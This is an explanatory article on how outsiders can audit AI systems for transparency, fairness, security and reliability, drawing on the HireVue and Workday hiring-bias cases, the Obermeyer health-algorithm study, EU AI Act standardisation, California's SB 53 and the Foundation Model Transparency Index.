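# Transparency, Fairness, Security and Reliability of AI Systems: How Outsiders Can Check Them

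## What it takes to hold an AI system to account from outside

External accountability for AI means that an organisation must explain and justify its AI system to outsiders, who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. The outsiders may be regulators, courts, researchers, journalists, customers, or the people the system helps make decisions about. The organisation may be the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. These are often separate companies, which causes much of the difficulty in holding them to account.

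Companies in both roles describe their systems as transparent, fair, secure and reliable, but outsiders can seldom tell whether these descriptions are true. Buyers of household appliances and readers of company accounts face the same problem, but they can rely on test laboratories and auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer products, corporate financial statements or food supply chains, and that this gap is becoming harder to defend as the systems spread.

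### An actor and a forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William the Conqueror required the landowners of England to render a count of what they held, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Book. Today it is the powerful who are expected to account to the people under them. Bovens gives this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) before setting out a definition of accountability that AI scholars have since borrowed.

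Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted to establish whether European officials answered to anyone. He used a narrow definition of accountability, with parts that one can look for, because the everyday sense of roughly "good behaviour" was too loose to help. In his definition, an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum is a specific person or body, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

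Much of what people call accountability falls outside this definition. Publishing information is not enough by itself, because no particular forum has to examine it. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability. Consulting the public before a decision also falls outside the definition, because an account concerns past conduct.

Scholars disagreed over whether accountability requires consequences. Some held that reporting and debate were enough, but Bovens thought that the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He preferred the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish, and because a forum may also approve or reward. Someone other than the forum can deliver the consequence, as when an audit office exposes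 waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

When the definition is applied to AI rather than public officials, "holding an AI system to account" means holding its developer or deployer to account for it, because software cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer for a bad one. Besides legal obligations, Bovens allows for informal and self-imposed ones, such as voluntary audits. This matters because AI developers voluntarily tell outsiders a good deal. A voluntary account counts if a specific body can question it and the answer may have consequences, so a company blog post does not count.

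### An interview tool and the people around it

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, a law firm and the advocacy group Public Justice filed a complaint on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked at the financial software company Intuit. The complaint names Intuit and HireVue, which sells AI software for assessing job applicants (Public Justice, 2025).

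D.K. had applied for promotion to seasonal manager. HireVue's software plays pre-recorded questions, then records and transcribes the applicant's spoken answers. According to Public Justice's case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, the software transcribes accented speech inaccurately, and D.K. speaks with a deaf accent. The National Law Review reports that the platform scored each candidate and that some of its audio had no subtitles. D.K. asked for human captioning but did not receive it. She did not get the promotion, and the automated feedback allegedly advised her to "practice active listening". All of this is the complainants' account.

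HireVue is the developer, Intuit is the deployer and D.K. is the applicant. D.K. has the most at stake but the least information. She saw one set of questions and one piece of feedback, and could not know how the software would have treated the same answers in another voice. The regulators are the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In Bovens's terms, the regulators are the forum, and the two companies are actors who must explain themselves to it. A checker independent of both companies could supply what the regulators need to judge that explanation. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the central allegation is that the tool performs worse on non-white, deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. A checker could play recordings of different speakers to the software, count the transcription errors for each group and report the difference.

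When one company builds an AI system and another uses it, each can blame the other for the outcome. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he alleges that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Workday answered in November 2026 that it "made none of the decisions". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes the court filings, adds Workday's explanation that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If the court accepts this, applicants may have to seek an explanation from each employer separately, and an employer may know little about how Workday built the software.

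### Four properties, four kinds of check

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which cover transparency, fairness, security and reliability. Transparency means that outsiders can get accurate information about a system and how an organisation builds and uses it. Fairness means that a system does not treat some groups worse than others without good reason. Reliability means that a system consistently does what it should under the conditions it was built for. Security means that a system follows its rules and protects its data even when someone is trying to make it fail.

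Transparency concerns what the organisation tells outsiders, so a checker compares its statements with the facts. For example, if a vendor's brochure gives an accuracy figure for its transcripts, the checker finds out whether the figure is for the version that the employer used. This doesn't establish whether the product is good, since a fully transparent company can still sell a bad one.

Checking fairness requires comparing groups. One garbled interview proves little, since even a tool that treats everybody alike makes mistakes. A good average can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose software garbles 2 per cent of the interviews of 950 hearing applicants and 40 per cent of the interviews of 50 deaf applicants. That makes 19 + 20 = 39 failures in 1,000 interviews, or 3.9 per cent overall, which might look respectable on its own.

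That overall figure measures reliability. It is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, across the usual mix of uses, and a checker can estimate it from a sample.

An attacker looks for a case that works and then repeats it, so the rate of accidental errors does not measure how secure a system is. Software that misjudges one answer in a million by accident could misjudge every answer from an applicant who has learned which odd phrase inflates the score. The checker therefore has to specify the attacker's knowledge, tools and time, and failed attacks are evidence only about attackers of that kind.

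### From principles to claims

By the end of the 2010s, more than 80 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published principles for how they would behave in developing AI. Outsiders could rarely check whether a company followed its principles, and a company lost little by breaking them. After a workshop on this problem in San Francisco in April 2019, Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). The report compared AI with air travel, where passengers board an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

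The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The report's examples of what developers say include a promise to act in line with society's interests and an assurance that their cloud services are secure, but neither is worded precisely enough to tell what would count as a breach.

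To make such wording checkable, the report used a method from aviation and nuclear engineering called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The engineer states a top-level claim, breaks it into narrower subclaims, and connects each subclaim to evidence with an explicit argument. Anything without support is then visible as an assumption.

A developer might claim that its interview software is fair to deaf applicants. One subclaim might be that, in a named version of the software and in English-language interviews for customer-service jobs, the share of wrongly transcribed words is at most two percentage points higher for deaf speakers than for hearing ones. The evidence would be a set of recordings with careful human transcripts. The argument would be that the software scores the transcript, so equally good transcripts put applicants on an equal footing. Writing the argument out makes its weak point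 easy to find. The scoring might penalise phrases that deaf speakers use more often, even if the transcripts are accurate, so the developer needs another subclaim about the scoring, with its own evidence.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also explained why verifiable claims would not be enough. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. A verifiable claim may go unchecked because nobody demands a check. And if a check shows a claim to be false, the people the system harms may lack the power to force a correction, which is one reason the report also called for regulation.

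Much of the later debate has been about who gets to see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues returned to the subject in January 2026, arguing that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine non-public material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible.

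### What a claim needs

An outsider who wants to act on a claim needs a criterion, evidence, access to that evidence, an independent checker, and a consequence if the claim turns out to be false.

The criterion is the measure, threshold and conditions that decide whether the claim is true. In *Assessing AI*, a survey from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) advises evaluators to fix the threshold before the test and to disclose which version of the system they examined. If the threshold isn't fixed beforehand, an organisation can choose one to suit the result.

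Evidence usually comes from a sample, and a sample leaves room for luck. Suppose a developer claims that its software garbles at most 15 per cent of interviews with deaf applicants. A checker runs 100 recordings and counts 20 failures. The best single estimate is 20 per cent, but another 100 recordings would probably have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with the measurement. For a share p in a sample of n independent cases, a common approximation to the 95 per cent interval is

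p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here that gives 0.20 ± 0.078, or roughly 12 to 28 per cent. If a checker repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The developer's 15 per cent lies inside the interval, so the test neither refutes nor confirms the claim. With 200 failures in 1,000 recordings, the interval would narrow to between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, and the test would refute the claim. The calculation allows only for chance, so even 1,000 recordings would be a poor guide to interviews at a kitchen table if the checker made them all in a quiet studio.

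After the first 100 recordings, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit (a systematic check against stated criteria) as a statistical test of a starting presumption, like a presumption in court. If the checker presumes that the software meets the claim, 20 failures in 100 are not enough to overturn that presumption. But if the developer must prove the claim, the same result doesn't prove it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), places the responsibility on those who release AI systems.

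Access determines which evidence a checker can gather. With black-box access, the checker can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. With white-box access, the checker can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also examining every component.

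They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it yields evidence about the system that people will face. Training data or the model's design cannot replace it, since the same data and design can produce models that behave differently. But outputs don't show what the developers intended or how carefully they worked, and both often matter in law. Answering some security questions requires access to the model's weights. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, gives the example of a checker who retrains a language model slightly to find out whether its safeguards survive. Researchers have begun to run experiments that measure how much each kind of access adds. D.K. had less than black-box access, since she could not choose her inputs or try again.

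An organisation's own staff usually have the best access to its AI systems. Their checks can go deep and catch faults before release, but the organisation decides what they examine and whether anyone else learns the results. Bogen grades independence by who chooses the systems to examine, the questions to ask and the findings to publish. Cen and Alur divide outsiders into two groups. External auditors work for the organisation under contract, as under New York City's law on hiring tools, while third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, are not paid by it. Journalists can investigate any question and publish what they find, but they often have access only to the public product.

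Audits, as Diakopoulos puts it, produce information for others to act on. Even a sound, independent audit changes nothing unless a regulator, judge, customer or board understands the finding and uses it. The audited organisation, meanwhile, has a strong incentive to dispute the method.

People who go to court may also struggle to get a finding. Mobley filed his suit in 2023, and the hearing on whether it can proceed as a class action will take place in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday has asked the judge to dissolve that group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them. Applicants can hardly produce such evidence on their own, because Workday and its customers would hold any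 record of which feature scored whom.

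## Turning a property into a requirement that can be checked

A vendor's claim that its interview software is "fair to deaf applicants" can't be tested until someone specifies which version of the system and which people the claim covers, what to measure, what threshold to apply, how to run the test, how much uncertainty to allow and when the result expires. If any of these is left open, two competent checkers can examine the same software and reach opposite conclusions.

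### From a word to a criterion

The earlier subclaim about transcription, with its limit of two percentage points between deaf and hearing speakers, leaves several of these decisions open.

Customers can often change an AI system's settings, so a version number alone doesn't identify the system. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) turns the law's text into a list of criteria. One criterion requires the audited company to list every setting a user can change, identify those that affect who gets selected, and disclose the combination it tested.

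"Deaf applicants" include people who lost their hearing at sixty and people who have never heard speech, and software may transcribe their speech very differently. A criterion therefore needs to define who belongs to the group, and the data must fit that definition. Lam and colleagues require the company to justify its choice of dataset and disclose how it learned people's race and sex. If the company leaves out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the sample, it must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. The only characteristics a New York audit must cover are race or ethnicity and sex, so an audit that met only the legal minimum would not examine deafness.

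For transcription, the usual quantity to measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in a careful human transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software replaced, dropped and added. If an applicant says 500 words and the software replaces 20, drops 10 and adds 5, the rate is 35/500, or 7 per cent.

The threshold is a value judgement. No measurement can show that two extra wrong words in a hundred are acceptable and three are not, so somebody has to decide and be ready to defend the decision. The test procedure specifies where the recordings come from, who makes the human transcripts and whether the vendor may see the recordings beforehand, since a vendor that has seen them could tune the software to them.

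The rule on uncertainty can decide the verdict by itself. Suppose a checker tests 200 deaf and 200 hearing speakers and works out each person's word error rate. The average is 1.2 points higher for the deaf speakers. Rates vary from speaker to speaker, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 points in the deaf group and 4 in the hearing group. For a difference d between the averages of two groups, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ speakers, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

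d ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

That gives 1.2 ± 0.89, or about 0.3 to 2.1 points. The software passes if the criterion applies to the best estimate, but fails if the whole interval has to lie below two points. With 400 speakers in each group and the same averages and spreads, the interval would shrink to between 0.6 and 1.8 points and the software would pass under either rule, so the stricter rule gives the vendor a reason to pay for the larger test.

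Results also become outdated because vendors change their models and the pool of job applicants changes. Under Lam and colleagues' criteria, an analysis must normally be less than a year old.

With all this settled, the vendor's claim might read:

> This claim covers version 4.2 with default settings, used for English-language interviews for customer-service jobs that applicants record at home. The average word error rate is at most two percentage points higher for applicants who describe themselves as deaf than for hearing applicants. An independent laboratory tests the system on recordings the vendor has not seen, from at least 400 speakers in each group, and measures errors against transcripts by two human transcribers. The claim holds only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below two points. It lapses after twelve months or when the vendor changes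 the speech-recognition model, whichever comes first.

This is a much smaller claim than "fair", and it leaves out the scoring.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

A criterion can settle all these points and still test the wrong quantity. This happened with a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the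 55th.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm would therefore have passed a check that required equal scores to mean roughly equal costs.

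Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to Black patients' relations with doctors and the health system. Because less money was spent on equally sick Black patients, a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated their need for care.

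To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. Wherever a White patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They tested the effect of retraining on a better target separately, though the 46.5 per cent figure is sometimes mistaken for the result of that test. They trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic conditions model. Predicting this one measure of health therefore helped a good deal, but less than the swaps did.

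The industry's own measure of accuracy could not have exposed the problem. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Outcomes, processes and disclosures

The transcription criterion is a requirement on outcomes because it sets what the system has to achieve. If an independent checker confirms that the software meets it, outsiders can conclude that the tested version had this property under the test conditions.

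Other requirements concern what the organisation does. A law may require a developer to examine its training data for bias, or to put a named person in charge of the problem. An auditor can confirm to outsiders that the developer took these steps, but this doesn't show whether the steps worked.

A disclosure requirement obliges an organisation to publish information, which outsiders can use to compare it with rivals and hold it to what it has said. Local Law 144 is largely a disclosure requirement. As Lam and colleagues point out, a tool does not have to pass its bias audit. The employer complies if the audit took place within the past year and a summary of the results is public. It could publish an impact ratio of 0.5, meaning that the tool selected one group at half the rate of the most selected group, and still comply with Local Law 144.

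Outcome requirements can miss faults that don't show in the finished product. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) give the example of an attacker who tampers with training data in ways that leave no perceptible trace in the model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where regulators oversee design and production because nobody can tell from the end product alone whether it is safe.

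Management-system standards apply this thinking to a whole organisation. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds. A certificate is evidence that the organisation works this way. The standard doesn't limit how many words interview software may get wrong, so a vendor's product could pass or fail the transcription criterion whether or not the vendor is certified.

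### How the EU AI Act delegates the detail

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements of all three kinds for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. Most of these requirements apply to the developer, which the Act calls the provider.

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on what it finds. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for interpreting the system's output and using it properly. It does not require the provider to give a job applicant any information. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness (continuing to work despite errors and unexpected inputs) and cybersecurity.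 The instructions must state the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it.

None of these articles contains a threshold. The detail is supposed to come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's request to them, companies have an incentive to follow the standards because, once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Before a standard is cited, the Commission reviews whether it reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

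The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. It is designed mainly to help them meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation (*CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

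Standards closer to the product are behind schedule. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, those on bias, dataset quality, transparency, cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision are still in development. None of the major European standards it lists as published sets requirements for accuracy or robustness. The cybersecurity draft reached public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*.

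The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites these delays in the standards among its reasons for amending the Act. High-risk duties were generally due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already fall under EU safety law. A deaf applicant in Europe who faces the same kind of interview software as D.K. will therefore not have these protections until December 2027, and may wait longer for an official way to measure them.

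### Letting developers write the requirement

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires the largest developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its framework must describe, among other things, how it sets them and what it does when a model reaches them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

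An outsider can check whether a developer kept to its framework, but a framework that promises little is easy to keep to. Manheim and colleagues, writing before SB 53 became law, compared firms that set their own standards to a business that refuses an outside audit of its accounts because it has checked them itself. They also criticised OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which let the company respond to a high-risk finding by adding safeguards until it could argue that the system fell below a threshold the company had set.

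Still, the Californian approach is useful where nobody knows what to measure. For example, there is no agreed metric, comparable to the word error rate, for the risk that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon. Until there is one, outsiders can compare a developer's published framework with the developer's conduct and with what its competitors promise.

### The criterion audit

For vague laws, Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions. The system counts as complying with a given law or standard only if it meets all of them. The auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each condition from the available evidence. Auditors would need accreditation, and at least part of the result would be public.

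The auditor starts with a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion. Next, the auditor tests whether the evidence is true, for instance by reading original message logs or watching staff rerun the bias calculation. In the final report, the auditor states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and their conclusions. A certificate records the pass or fail.

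In this design, the company runs the tests and the auditor examines them. Lam and colleagues prefer this partly because auditors may be poor judges of their own tests, and partly because it is practical for companies with hundreds of algorithms. They accept that direct testing by the auditor may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

New York's law makes only one explicit technical demand, an analysis of impact ratios. The audit criteria written for it go further. A company with an impact ratio below 0.8 can still pass, but it has to explain why the group is at a disadvantage. The criteria also cover who in the company answers for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. One example given with the criteria shows why a table of ratios isn't enough. Suppose a hiring tool displays candidates in pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. If the company's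 risk assessment reveals this, the auditor can ask whether the "selection rate" takes the page into account. Without the risk assessment, the auditor might check the arithmetic of a ratio that has little to do with who gets an interview.

Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, a company that has sold such audits since 2022, so they have both practical experience of the method and a commercial interest in it. They acknowledge that a company can shop around for a lenient auditor and that a criterion audit can be no better than the law it is based on. Local Law 144, for example, does not require anyone to reduce the bias that an audit finds.

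### Who decides what counts

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that most audits begin too late, after an institution has chosen what its system should achieve. This can lead to what they call "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, the system meets the target, and the choice is presented to the public with an audit's authority. They want audits to record who set the objective, which alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure represents the social goal. They also want auditors to check who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors and who can contest its decisions. Such an audit would have required the health-care algorithm's developer to justify using cost as a stand-in for need.

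European standard-setting gives the objection some support. When a complainant asked the Commission about the committee that writes the AI standards, the Commission replied that the minutes "cannot be shared broadly with the general public", citing data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, took up the matter. The draft standard on bias includes a company's own view of which bias matters. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification of the system.

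The rush to finish the standards has narrowed the discussion further. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked that small groups of already active experts finish drafting the delayed standards, as the European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard can therefore take effect with a flaw that someone pointed out during the enquiry. The enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. Critics complain that a smaller drafting group weakens consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

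Manheim and colleagues doubt that detailed, fixed standards suit AI. Models change faster than committees can write standards, and a standard for auditing ChatGPT as it was in 2022 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023. Developers may train on a test once its contents are public. A numerical limit on bias can also become a target, because if reducing bias costs money, companies have a reason to reduce it only to just below the limit.

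One proposal is a permanent audit standards board modeled on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards and gives guidance when new questions come up. The board would bring together developers, auditors, regulators and the public. It would work mainly from principles, such as openness about how a developer trained a model, and add specific rules and minimum standards that it could revise quickly.

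Unlike a principle, fixed criteria let anyone repeat the test, compare two vendors and know beforehand what would count as failure. A principle needs interpretation, which gives a company more reason to look for a friendly interpreter. A board's members would still have to make the value judgements in standards, and Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent industry from capturing the process. They leave the board's funding and structure to negotiations that would include AI companies.

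The better choice seems to depend on how well people understand the measure. For transcription errors or hiring rates, a number fixed before the test is hard to improve on, as long as someone reviews it periodically. The case for a board is much stronger for the dangerous capabilities of new models, where this year's test may be useless next year. An auditor will test for whatever criterion it is given, such as cost, so under either arrangement the people the system affects need a say in what is measured before testing starts.

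## Transparency: what is disclosed and whether it is true

Outsiders mostly learn about an AI system from what its developer or deployer publishes. If a vendor of interview software publishes nothing about deaf applicants, a checker can only report the omission. If it publishes that the software "works well for all kinds of voices", the claim is too vague to test. If it publishes a word error rate for deaf speakers, a checker can measure the rate and check whether the figure is true.

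### What organisations publish

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. It is a short document about one model that covers what the model is for, what it should not be used for, how the developer tested it, and how the results differ between groups of people. A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. Developers of the most capable models also use system cards to report their tests for dangerous abilities.

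Data documentation describes the data a developer used to train or test a model. It covers who collected the data and why, what it contains, how the developer cleaned it, and which uses it is unsuitable for. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a shorter summary of their training data, using an official template.

Safety frameworks, such as those SB 53 requires, describe what a developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. The people a system affects may see none of these documents, and often receive only a notice that software will help decide their case.

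*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that many companies publish what they call a model card or technical report but leave out basic facts about the model, such as its size and design.

### Scoring disclosure

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Index. It covers companies that develop foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that other companies can build products on. The third and latest edition, published in December 2025, scores 13 companies, each on its flagship model from spring 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones scored.

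Each company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data. Each indicator has notes on what counts as a sufficient answer. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers independently, agreed on 89.4 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by almost 10 points.

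The scoring method gives developers a point for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. A developer that reports paying its data workers badly earns the same point as one that reports paying them well. A developer can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. The method does not test whether an answer is true.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Next were Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, which both sell mainly to businesses. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

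The companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, where they earned 15 per cent of the available points on average. They earned 25 per cent for information on how people use their models, 26 per cent for computing power and 29 per cent for the models' impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact, but all 13 published terms of use, a log of changes and a list of prohibited uses.

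Wan and colleagues offer reasons for this pattern. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Companies may also regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Good results on capability tests help sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits. Twelve companies published capability results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

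A company can release a model's weights and still not be transparent. Anyone can run and inspect the flagship models of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, yet these companies scored between 26 and 32. The weights let outsiders study what a model does, but don't reveal what went into it or who uses it.

### Did transparency collapse?

The 2025 average is far below the 2024 average of 58, but the two editions measured different things. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as the first edition. In 2025 the researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Several became stricter. For example, developers could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now have to list the capabilities they specifically trained for.

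The group of companies also changed. Five of the 14 dropped out, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Without the newcomers, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. This probably lowered scores by itself, because a company that writes its own report can include new information. For the six companies that did not submit one, the researchers had to search for information that was already public.

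Companies that stopped publishing information are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Some companies did become more secretive, but the 17-point fall does not measure how much.

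It is difficult to establish that a company has not disclosed something. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search the public record. On average, the agent missed information that the people found on 8 indicators per company and found additional information on 13. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant. Before reporting that a company has published nothing on a subject, a checker should therefore search in more than one way and ask the company.

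### Testing what a company publishes

A checker can test whether a disclosure is specific enough to be wrong by trying to describe an observation that would contradict it. IBM reported that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for trial runs to choose settings, the final pre-training run, and later training and experiments. Anyone with access to IBM's accounts could refute those figures if they were wrong. A statement that a company "invests heavily in data quality" is too vague for anyone to refute.

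A precise figure can mislead readers who don't know how the company calculated it. Meta's model card for Llama 4 puts greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tonnes by one method and zero by another, which accounts for Meta's clean-energy purchases. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who saw only the zero might conclude that training used no fossil fuel.

Some false statements come to light through arithmetic alone. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the energy was between 2.05 × 10¹² and 2.74 × 10¹² joules. Dividing the operations by the energy gives

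6 × 10²³ / 2.74 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule

at the high end of the energy range, and about 2.9 × 10¹¹ at the low end. A checker can compare this with the published efficiency of the chips the company used. If the chips cannot do that much work per joule, at least one of the figures is wrong. If they can, the figures are plausible, though both could still be false.

A checker can also repeat a developer's tests, given the code and the exact prompts. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published these for their capability tests, and only IBM published them for its risk tests. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a checker could reproduce a high score and still not know whether the model had solved the problems or memorised the answers.

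The most demanding way to check data documentation is to rebuild the training set. The checker collects the listed versions of the sources, applies the filters the developer describes, and compares the size, languages and subjects of the result with the published figures. A large mismatch suggests that the documentation is incomplete or wrong, unless some sources have since changed or disappeared. A match shows that the documented process could have produced such a data set, but the checker needs the original data or reliable records of the training run to establish that the developer trained on it.

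Few developers make this check possible. According to Stanford HAI, IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to describe its data in enough detail for researchers to replicate it, and to give outside bodies such as auditors access to it. In August 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, analysed sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

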